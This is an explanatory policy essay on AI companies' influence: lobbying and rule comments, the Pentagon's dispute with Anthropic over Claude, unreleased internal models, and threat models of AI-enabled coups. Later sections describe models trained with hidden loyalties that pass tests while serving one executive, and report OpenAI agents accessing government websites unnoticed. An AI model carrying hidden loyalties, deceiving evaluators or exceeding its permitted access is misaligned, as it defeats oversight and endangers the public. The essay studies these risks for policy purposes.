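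Written comments on proposed rules are easier to study, because US agencies generally have to invite and publish them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as comments from businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies gained influence by overwhelming regulators with technical material. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at about three times the rate that individual companies did.

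This is good evidence against the idea that companies win by flooding the public record. It is weaker evidence about their private knowledge, since a company describing its own unreleased model has no outside source to cite. The study also doesn't cover private briefings, and Tran and colleagues note that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

### Telling capture from advocacy

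Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it oversees. In 1971 the economist George Stigler described the classic form, in which established firms welcome strict rules, such as licences, because newcomers struggle to meet them. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, however, worried more about rules that are too weak. Some pointed to attempts to soften the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing-power threshold for stricter duties.

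Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. This excludes good rules that companies asked for and bad rules that legislatures wrote without any help from industry.

For example, a large developer might propose that every company pay for a $20 million safety test before it releases a model. The rule would hurt small rivals, so the proposal looks suspicious. But if independent experts found that small companies' models were just as dangerous and that no cheaper test worked, the rule would serve the public interest, whatever the developer hoped to gain. If only the largest models were dangerous, the same rule would mainly protect the developer from competition. Anthropic's draft AI bill of 2026 should be judged on the same kind of evidence. The company's authorship is a good reason to read the bill closely, but it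 doesn't settle whether the bill is good.

This test requires some agreement about what the public interest is, and the experts had little. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy, but they were interviewed in early 2024, when there was little AI regulation to capture.

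Birhane and colleagues reach a much more alarming conclusion and call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and searched 100 news articles for them. They found 249 instances across 89 of the articles.

Those numbers depend heavily on how the team chose and read the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from a collection that the team's own experts had gathered while discussing capture, but in 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two researchers labelled each article separately. Their labels matched exactly for 21 articles and did not overlap at all for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. Wei and colleagues do not claim that any of the mechanisms changed a rule, and some of the mechanisms, such as complaining in public about unfair rules, are ordinary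 advocacy by their definition. The study is more useful as a list of tactics than as a measure of how much capture there is.

Other groups can also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, schools, media companies and the healthcare industry. Any of them might press a new AI regulator to block products that would benefit the public.

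### What the law makes public

US law reveals a good deal about lobbying and super PACs, and much less about the other channels.

| Channel | What the public can see | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Quarterly spending, lobbyists' names, subjects, and which agencies and houses of Congress they contacted | What they said, and most meetings between executives and officials |
| Super PACs | Donors and spending | The people behind a shell company that gives or receives money |
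| Political nonprofits | Some election spending | Most donors |
| Staff movement | Lobbyists' recent government jobs, senior officials' investments | Informal advice, most job talks |
| Research funding | Whatever universities, journals or companies choose to publish | Many grants and their terms |
| Comments on proposed rules | Nearly all written comments | Calls and briefings outside the formal process |

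Disclosure is incomplete even in the more transparent channels of influence. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### Plans to share the wealth

In October 2026, while AI companies were regulating themselves under a voluntary accord with the White House, some of them began to propose ways of sharing their wealth. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) compared three plans.

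Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new fund for the public benefit. If the company were worth $2 trillion, the fund would hold $100 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. With earlier pledges from founders and employees, roughly a fifth of Anthropic's shares would go to such causes.

Altman suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a public investment fund. The fund could pay citizens directly, as Alaska's oil fund does. Congress would probably have to approve the plan, which was still at an early stage.

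Musk promised every American child one share in SpaceX in 2027. The gift would cost $10.5 billion at October's price, or roughly $145 a child.

In the companies' defense, they could have kept this money. Congress may take years to agree on how to tax AI profits, if it ever does, and in the meantime a private fund could help people who lose their jobs. Shares would also let ordinary families gain from a boom that has mostly enriched founders and investors.

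The less generous reading is that donations lack the controls a democracy normally has over how wealth is shared. Elected legislators set taxes and decide how to spend them, companies have to pay, and voters can remove the legislators. A donor decides how much to give, when and to whom, and may give less than promised. VandeHei and Allen note that Musk has a history of spectacular promises that came to nothing, and ask who gets to define the public good.

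The plans differ on that point. Altman's would leave the most to elected officials, Musk's would let families decide what to do with their share, and Anthropic's would let whoever runs the fund choose the causes. Public ownership of the kind in Altman's plan is also one of the remedies proposed for concentrated power.

Gifts on this scale could also bring political influence, whether or not the donors intend it. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose money if its own regulators reduced the company's profits. Millions of families with SpaceX shares would have a small reason to oppose rules that might lower the stock price.

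What Congress does next will largely determine whether the plans replace taxation. If it taxes the companies as it would have without the gifts, the gifts are extra money for the public. If it taxes them less because of the gifts, a few founders will make choices that voters used to make.

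## How do governments come to depend on AI companies?

An AI company can try to influence a government from outside, through lobbying and donations. It can also gain influence as a supplier, once an agency relies on its model so heavily that dropping it would cause serious loss.

### How dependence builds

Dependence usually starts with a trial. An agency tests a model on one task, finds that it saves time and signs a contract. Engineers then connect the model to the agency's records, security staff approve it, and employees build their routines around it. Over the next few years, the people who used to do the work retire or take other jobs, and nobody maintains the old software. The agency can still legally leave, but leaving would now cost more than accepting the supplier's terms.

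Suppose a benefits agency pays $5 million a year for a model that reads claims. Replacing it would cost $20 million, including $12 million for new software and $8 million to hire and train claims staff. If the supplier charges an extra $3 million a year for five years, the agency loses $15 million by staying and $20 million by leaving, so it stays. During the trial period, leaving would have cost almost nothing, and the agency would have left over the same price increase. The supplier could also use its stronger position to ask for lighter audits or a say in how the agency uses the model.

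The US military's adoption of Claude followed the early part of this path. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists the later dates. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August Anthropic agreed to supply all three branches of the federal government. Defense contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the military, so the department came to rely on Claude even where it hadn't bought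 it directly.

Two years was probably too short for the military to lose the staff who had done this work before. But at least one civilian agency seems not to have known how much it relied on Claude. On 2 March 2026, three days after President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using it, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

### The dispute over military use

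Trump's order came out of a disagreement over two limits in Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 the company allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its policy.

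In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every limit and allow "all lawful uses", and in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. The department held that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add to them.

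On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

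Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help in the meantime. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. He made the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March his undersecretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei since December, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

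As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, Hegseth relied on two statutes. The company had to challenge them in separate courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked for the time being | 8 April: left in force for the time being |
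| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Next step | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The statute at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. But the government could not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it has no access to a model once the military has installed it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

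The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to use Claude posed a national-security risk under a 2018 procurement law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement, because the majority also held that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April, the same court had declined to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

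So the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the Pentagon stopped using Claude in early October. Anthropic's request for the full appeals court to rehear the case was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

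### A company constraining a state, or a state coercing a company

Supporters of the government think a private company tried to constrain an elected government's armed forces. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

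This argument has some merit. A phrase like "mass surveillance" needs interpretation, and officers can't easily pause an operation while lawyers argue about what it means. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in military decisions. Even so, nobody elected Amodei, and a company with worse judgment could use the same kind of clause to obstruct a legitimate operation.

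Anthropic's supporters think the government coerced the company. In May, Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government can simply decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth had gone much further by telling other companies to cut their ties with Anthropic. In its rehearing petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warned that the September ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The dispute gives other suppliers a reason to keep their objections to themselves.

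Judging by the court record, the government had more ways to apply pressure than Anthropic did. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, and Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude the military already had. But Anthropic kept its two limits and the military took its business elsewhere, so neither side got what it wanted from the other. If Anthropic had been the only company whose model was good enough, its refusal would have worked as a veto, and the government's supporters would have a much stronger case.

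Both sides were also bargaining over how far the military may use AI to watch Americans, a question Congress could have decided. Voters have little say in a company's usage policy or an undersecretary's draft contract.

### Security knowledge in private hands

While the government was defending the blacklisting in court, it was also trying to work with Anthropic on Mythos, the model that finds and exploits software flaws. Anthropic briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses the model for defensive security work, and it later gave some government partners access. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos at about that time. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together.

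Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, since attackers could use the same tool to break into systems that defenders had not yet repaired. But the limits also let a company decide who can repair their systems first. A hospital or a small country's tax office without access may not know that its software has a flaw.

The same problem arose with cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies wrote that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the flaws did not affect the new US "post-quantum"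 standards, which use different mathematics to resist future quantum computers.

The two companies told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, and the names of the affected algorithms. They are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Because the discovery dates are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of a head start the companies had over everyone else who needs to switch.

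The secrecy also made official warnings hard to interpret. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat in a separate statement. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and that the price of bitcoin plunged.

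Two days before those warnings, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. But only a small group of people can make that kind of judgment about the December findings.

The case for withholding the attacks is still strong. Publishing an attack before banks and governments have replaced the vulnerable systems would help criminals and hostile states, and the advice to switch to post-quantum encryption is the same whichever algorithm is weak. But the companies warn that other laboratories could make similar discoveries, so secrecy may not give banks and governments much more time. It also leaves the public relying on two companies, and on officials who learned of the flaws from them, for an account of how serious the flaws are.

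### Governments that depend on foreign companies

A government outside the United States that uses an American model depends on both the company and Washington. *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*, a July 2026 story about this in the Free Press Journal, described a new "report" on Western dependence on private AI companies. The story came from the Indian news agency IANS, which was summarising an article by Emanuele Rossi for the Politeia Research Foundation. The "report" is therefore one author's analysis, not an official assessment by Western governments.

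Rossi argues that states keep their legal authority and their armies but increasingly rely on technology that they neither develop nor own. At the G7 summit in France in June, Altman held one-to-one meetings with heads of government, which normally only other leaders get. Allies face an added difficulty because they build shared defenses on technology that one member can restrict on its own. The United States has already limited what it shares, and Rossi thinks the main question for its allies is whether they can predict their future access.

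Hegseth's announcement in February shows how this could happen. It applied to every contractor, supplier or partner of the US military, with no exception for foreign ones. Read literally, it would have required a European arms manufacturer that sold parts to the Pentagon to stop using Claude, even for work on its own country's defense. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a broad ban, but the manufacturer would have had to decide what to do six months earlier.

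Anthropic and OpenAI said in their statement on the cryptographic flaws that they had reported them to the US government, and they mentioned no other recipient. An ally that wanted the details might therefore have had to ask Washington.

Poorer countries are probably in an even weaker position. They buy too little to get special terms, and they have fewer engineers to test a model or replace it. A ministry that loses access to its supplier may have no domestic company to turn to, and it can't retaliate as the Pentagon did.

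Chinese open-weight models give such countries an alternative, though one of somewhat lower quality. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own tests suggested about two. Even an eight-month lag may hardly matter for sorting tax records or translating official letters, but it would matter more for defending a network against attackers who have the newest tools. These countries would also need people who could check the model for hidden faults.

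### What reduces dependence

The Pentagon could leave Anthropic because it had other suppliers. By June 2026 it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September.

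The Pentagon missed its deadline to stop using Claude. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC, explained that Claude was built into several systems, including Maven, a platform for sorting and analysing intelligence that the software company Palantir runs. He put the delay at about two months. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) put it at more than a month, which fits the dates better. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Palantir has an interest in saying that its platform works with any model, but these accounts don't contradict him.

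A very rich customer with several good alternatives needed about seven months to leave a supplier it had used for two years. A smaller agency would probably find switching harder, especially if it had not approved a second supplier in advance. Anthropic's security clearance alone took 18 months. Having several suppliers also helps less if they all run on the same cloud or insist on the same terms.

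A government can also run models itself. Training a frontier model would cost it billions of dollars, so in practice this mostly means running an open-weight model on its own computers. Grogan expects states to prefer such models because no supplier can take them away. The Claude case suggests that closed models differ less than this implies, since Anthropic could not reach the military's installed copies of Claude either. Anthropic could withhold the next model, but a government that relies on open weights also depends on somebody publishing a better version. Nationalising a developer would go much further.

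Contracts can prevent some of these problems at little cost. An agency can require a supplier to give notice before changing its terms, return the agency's records in a format that other software can read, and let the agency keep running the installed version while it looks for a replacement. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If the contract had required that help, Trump would have had less reason to threaten criminal consequences to secure it. A contract could also specify who decides whether a particular operation breaches a usage limit, and how quickly, which would have addressed part of Michael's complaint.

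None of this helps an agency whose remaining staff can't do the work without the supplier's model. Keeping people who can is expensive because on most days they duplicate the model's work, so a finance ministry looking for savings will consider cutting their jobs first.

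## What can a company do with AI that only it can use?

Frontier developers use their own models every day to write software and run experiments, a practice known as internal deployment. Some of these models are also sold, but the unreleased ones raise harder questions because other organizations may have nothing as capable. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model or compare it with a rival's, as an agency can with a model it buys.

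In principle, a company could use a model that only it can access for almost any work it would otherwise hire people to do at a computer. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of about ten million people. Amazon needs 1.5 million people to operate, according to 80,000 Hours. Human employees can also limit what a company does by refusing orders, resigning or talking to the press.

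### What outsiders know about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some public results support this account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Tests of unreleased models also uncovered the cryptographic flaws that the two companies disclosed in December.

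*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gave outsiders a rough measure of the gap in November 2026 by reporting the "pretraining loss" of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it three quarters has a loss of 0.29.

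The prediction loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It then fell steeply through GPT-6.2, and it is lower still for the next internal model, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). But outsiders can't tell from the loss what the internal model can do.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects the gap between companies' internal and released models to widen. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners and train the model for tasks that its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This slows work on the next model. Each release might also provoke the government, or workers who fear for their jobs. If a company expects to earn far more by reaching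 superintelligence first, selling its best current model may not seem worth the trouble.

Competition has so far pushed AI companies to release their models rather than keep them private. OpenAI won back business in 2026 by releasing better models, and both companies still need customers and investors. A developer with a secure lead would be under less pressure to release its models.

Safety could also become a reason to keep models internal. Mills's sources described a debate over whether to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only inside the companies. This would keep a dangerous tool away from criminals, but the company would be its only user. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Patel argues that if a model is too unreliable for the public, it is certainly too unreliable to build its successor.

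### What outsiders are entitled to know

Much of this information is public only because the companies chose to release it. Pachocki wrote that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

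Outside inspectors also work on terms that the company accepts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a fair reason. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where it had relied on redacted material, but readers can't check the reasoning.

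Investors have firmer rights, since a company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks. Anthropic disclosed in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). To meet the threshold, Anthropic's models must improve at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be the plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study, thinks the company has already crossed it.

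The public is entitled to much less. A 2025 California law requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public has no right to see them. At the White House on 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. The commitment names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026).

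### How a small lead in time becomes a large lead in ability

Suppose two developers make the same progress, one three months behind the other. At any moment, the leader is ahead by whatever it achieved in the last three months. If AI speeds up research, the leader achieves more in each three-month period, so the gap in ability grows even though the follower is still only three months behind.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, a three-month lead meant a loss about 0.0055 lower (0.022 ÷ 4).

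Now suppose the leader reaches the faster pace first. Over the next three months, its loss falls by 0.039, while its rival's falls by 0.0055. The leader is then 0.039 ahead, which is about 21 months of progress at the old pace. When the rival speeds up too, the gap stops growing but doesn't shrink.

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, mainly because loss is a poor measure of ability. GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4 but was much better, because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training. Loss doesn't reflect those stages, as Kaplan points out. It therefore understates how quickly models were improving before 2026 and probably exaggerates how much they have sped up since. Ivanov (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*) estimated that, among open-weight reasoning models, ability at a fixed loss still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier.

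The measurements may also be unreliable. They come only from OpenAI, which used a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how the company measured it. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls this doubtful but possible.

METR studied Anthropic using tests of what models can do, and found a much smaller speed-up. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The result depends heavily on the choice of tests and may not apply to messier work.

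| Estimate | Speed-up | Value of a three-month lead, in months of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss (Cotra and Denain) | about 7 | about 21 |
| Anthropic's models, main estimate (METR) | about 2 | about 6 |
| The same, with other companies' models included | 1.4 | about 4 |
| The same, lowest and highest results | 1.1 to 2.9 | about 3 to 9 |

Both figures for the lead, six months and 21 months, assume that research speeds up once and then stays at the new pace. If better models keep making research faster, the lead keeps growing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop this. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But the lead could shrink if rivals hire the leader's staff, copy its methods or steal its models.

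### Shaping the models that everyone else uses

A developer also has influence through the models it sells, because it decides how they behave. After pretraining, it trains the model further by rewarding the kinds of answers it wants, which are often judged against written rules. It also usually gives the finished model standing instructions, which users don't see. Changing the training or the instructions can alter the answers that millions of people get.

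Suppose 100 million people ask a chatbot about a bill to regulate AI, and new training makes one answer in fifty slightly more hostile to the bill. Two million people would get a more hostile answer, and none of them could tell, because the chatbot's wording already varies from one answer to the next.

Cruder changes are easier to spot. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed almost at once, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. A careful change to the model's training would probably have lasted longer.

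Some developers publish rules that forbid their models to help anyone take power illegitimately. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic reasons that people who seize power have historically needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and it wants Claude to refuse as those people sometimes have. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether the process is fair, whether courts or voters can still check the result, and whether anyone is hiding what they are doing. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec was less specific. It ruled out using the company's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life, and told models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own.

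When a company publishes rules for how its models should behave, outsiders can catch it breaking its commitments, and a model trained on those rules might refuse an order that a frightened employee would carry out. But the company can rewrite the rules or train another model without them. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-access models, and the company has acknowledged that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The public can't test how an unreleased model would respond to an order from the chief executive.

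The rules also mainly address seizures of power. Claude can help Anthropic write a lobbying plan or win a defense contract without breaking its constitution, so the rules do little about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without a takeover.

### Could a company outmatch a state?

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, June 2026) argues that the leading AI company could come to threaten even the United States. She starts from the claim that only AI can find software flaws fast enough to protect systems from other AI, and that the same may soon be true of defending against fraud, propaganda and drones. Police forces and armies would then depend on AI for protection.

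As long as several companies have similar models, a government can use one company's AI to guard against another's. Cotra thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI research speeds up enough, a lead of a few months could leave every other model too weak to defend against the best one. If the best model were Claude, for example, governments would have to rely entirely on Claude to protect them from Claude itself.

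The company could sell its AI to the government. If it had secretly trained the AI to obey its chief executive, that executive would in effect run the state. Or the company could keep the model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

Cotra repeatedly makes the argument conditional on how fast AI improves once it does most of the research. If progress is slower, rivals and governments have time to catch up. The argument is weakest on weapons, because a company that designed a new weapon would still have to build it, which takes factories, materials and months of work that suppliers might notice or satellites might detect. Even Amodei, in defining powerful AI, allows that the physical world may limit how fast it can act. 80,000 Hours calls the idea of overpowering a country through superior AI labour "even more sci-fi" than a coup using military AI.

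The dependence in Cotra's scenario doesn't require a secret weapon. The Pentagon could replace Claude because it had other suppliers, but in the scenario no other supplier would be good enough.

One reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation of the companies was much more likely. That would remove the private threat but give the executive branch control of the same models.

### Three ways AI could help a small group seize power

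Cotra's double agents are an example of a wider danger that researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, had described a year earlier. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identified three ways advanced AI could make a coup easier, even in an established democracy. Leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials would be best placed to attempt one.

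AI could be openly loyal to a leader. Every ruler depends on people who can refuse, including soldiers, civil servants and tax collectors. If AI systems that obeyed only the ruler replaced these people, the ruler could govern without their consent, and strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a similar temptation for autocrats, who often choose loyal but mediocre subordinates because capable ones might overthrow them. AI could let them watch capable subordinates closely or replace them.

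AI could also have hidden loyalties, behaving normally in tests while serving one person's interests. Company leaders are the greatest concern because they control the training. A chief executive could order AI systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models without any other human knowing. If those models helped to train their own successors, the loyalty could spread into government and military systems.

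A few people might also have exclusive access to models that are better than any human at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking, and use them to build up power until they could stage a coup. Internal deployment already gives a small group exclusive access to models, though weaker ones.

These dangers make one another worse. When a chief executive replaces most staff with obedient AI, fewer people remain who might discover a hidden loyalty in it, and outside auditors have a harder time detecting one when only the company can use the best model.

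These are all predictions about models more capable than top human experts in the relevant skills. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and an army would have to hand much of its work to AI before obedient machines could replace soldiers. But a coup might need far less than a fully automated army. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, because they persuaded other forces to stay out of the way.

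### How likely is it, and could a government stop it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous November post in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points of that.

Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the figures fall to roughly 12% and 4%, plus any risk from futures in which either assumption fails. The author combined gut estimates with a simple model that also uses gut estimates, and gave wide ranges. The figures are most useful for comparing one route with another.

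Heads of government play a part in most of these scenarios. The author thinks the most likely are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democracies in AI, and that a democracy's elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. The author considers a company acting alone less likely to succeed, because its own government would notice its growing power and could stop it.

The events of 2026 support the second half of that claim. A government can cancel contracts, demand records, arrest executives and shut off a data centre's electricity. In the dispute over Claude, Trump cut Anthropic off from federal agencies within a day, and the company had no comparable way to punish the government.

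It is less certain that the government could see the danger in time. It would have to know what a company was doing with an unreleased model, and the rules give it little right to find out. Even the company may not know. According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the securities regulator earlier in the year, and that it had not noticed the intrusion at the time. The government might also hesitate to act against a company whose models were defending its networks.

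An alliance with a head of government would remove the company's main obstacle, because the person with the authority to stop it would be its partner. That leader could shield the company from investigators or classify its work. In return, the company could supply AI to do jobs that officials and officers might refuse to do. This route seems more dangerous than a company acting alone because each partner would provide what the other lacked.

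Other institutions could still resist. Courts could rule against the partners, though the split rulings over Claude suggest that some judges would defer to the government on national security. Legislators could cut off funding, and rival companies would have strong reasons to expose them. The alliance might also fall apart by itself. A president could seize the company once he no longer needed its cooperation, and a chief executive who knew this might hold something back. These checks work best while people still do most of the government's work and can refuse to continue.

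### What boards and charters can prevent

A company's board is closer to its internal models than any regulator is. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, delay a training run or commission an audit of the models for hidden loyalties. A charter can require directors to consider the public as well as shareholders, and can give some votes to people with no financial stake.

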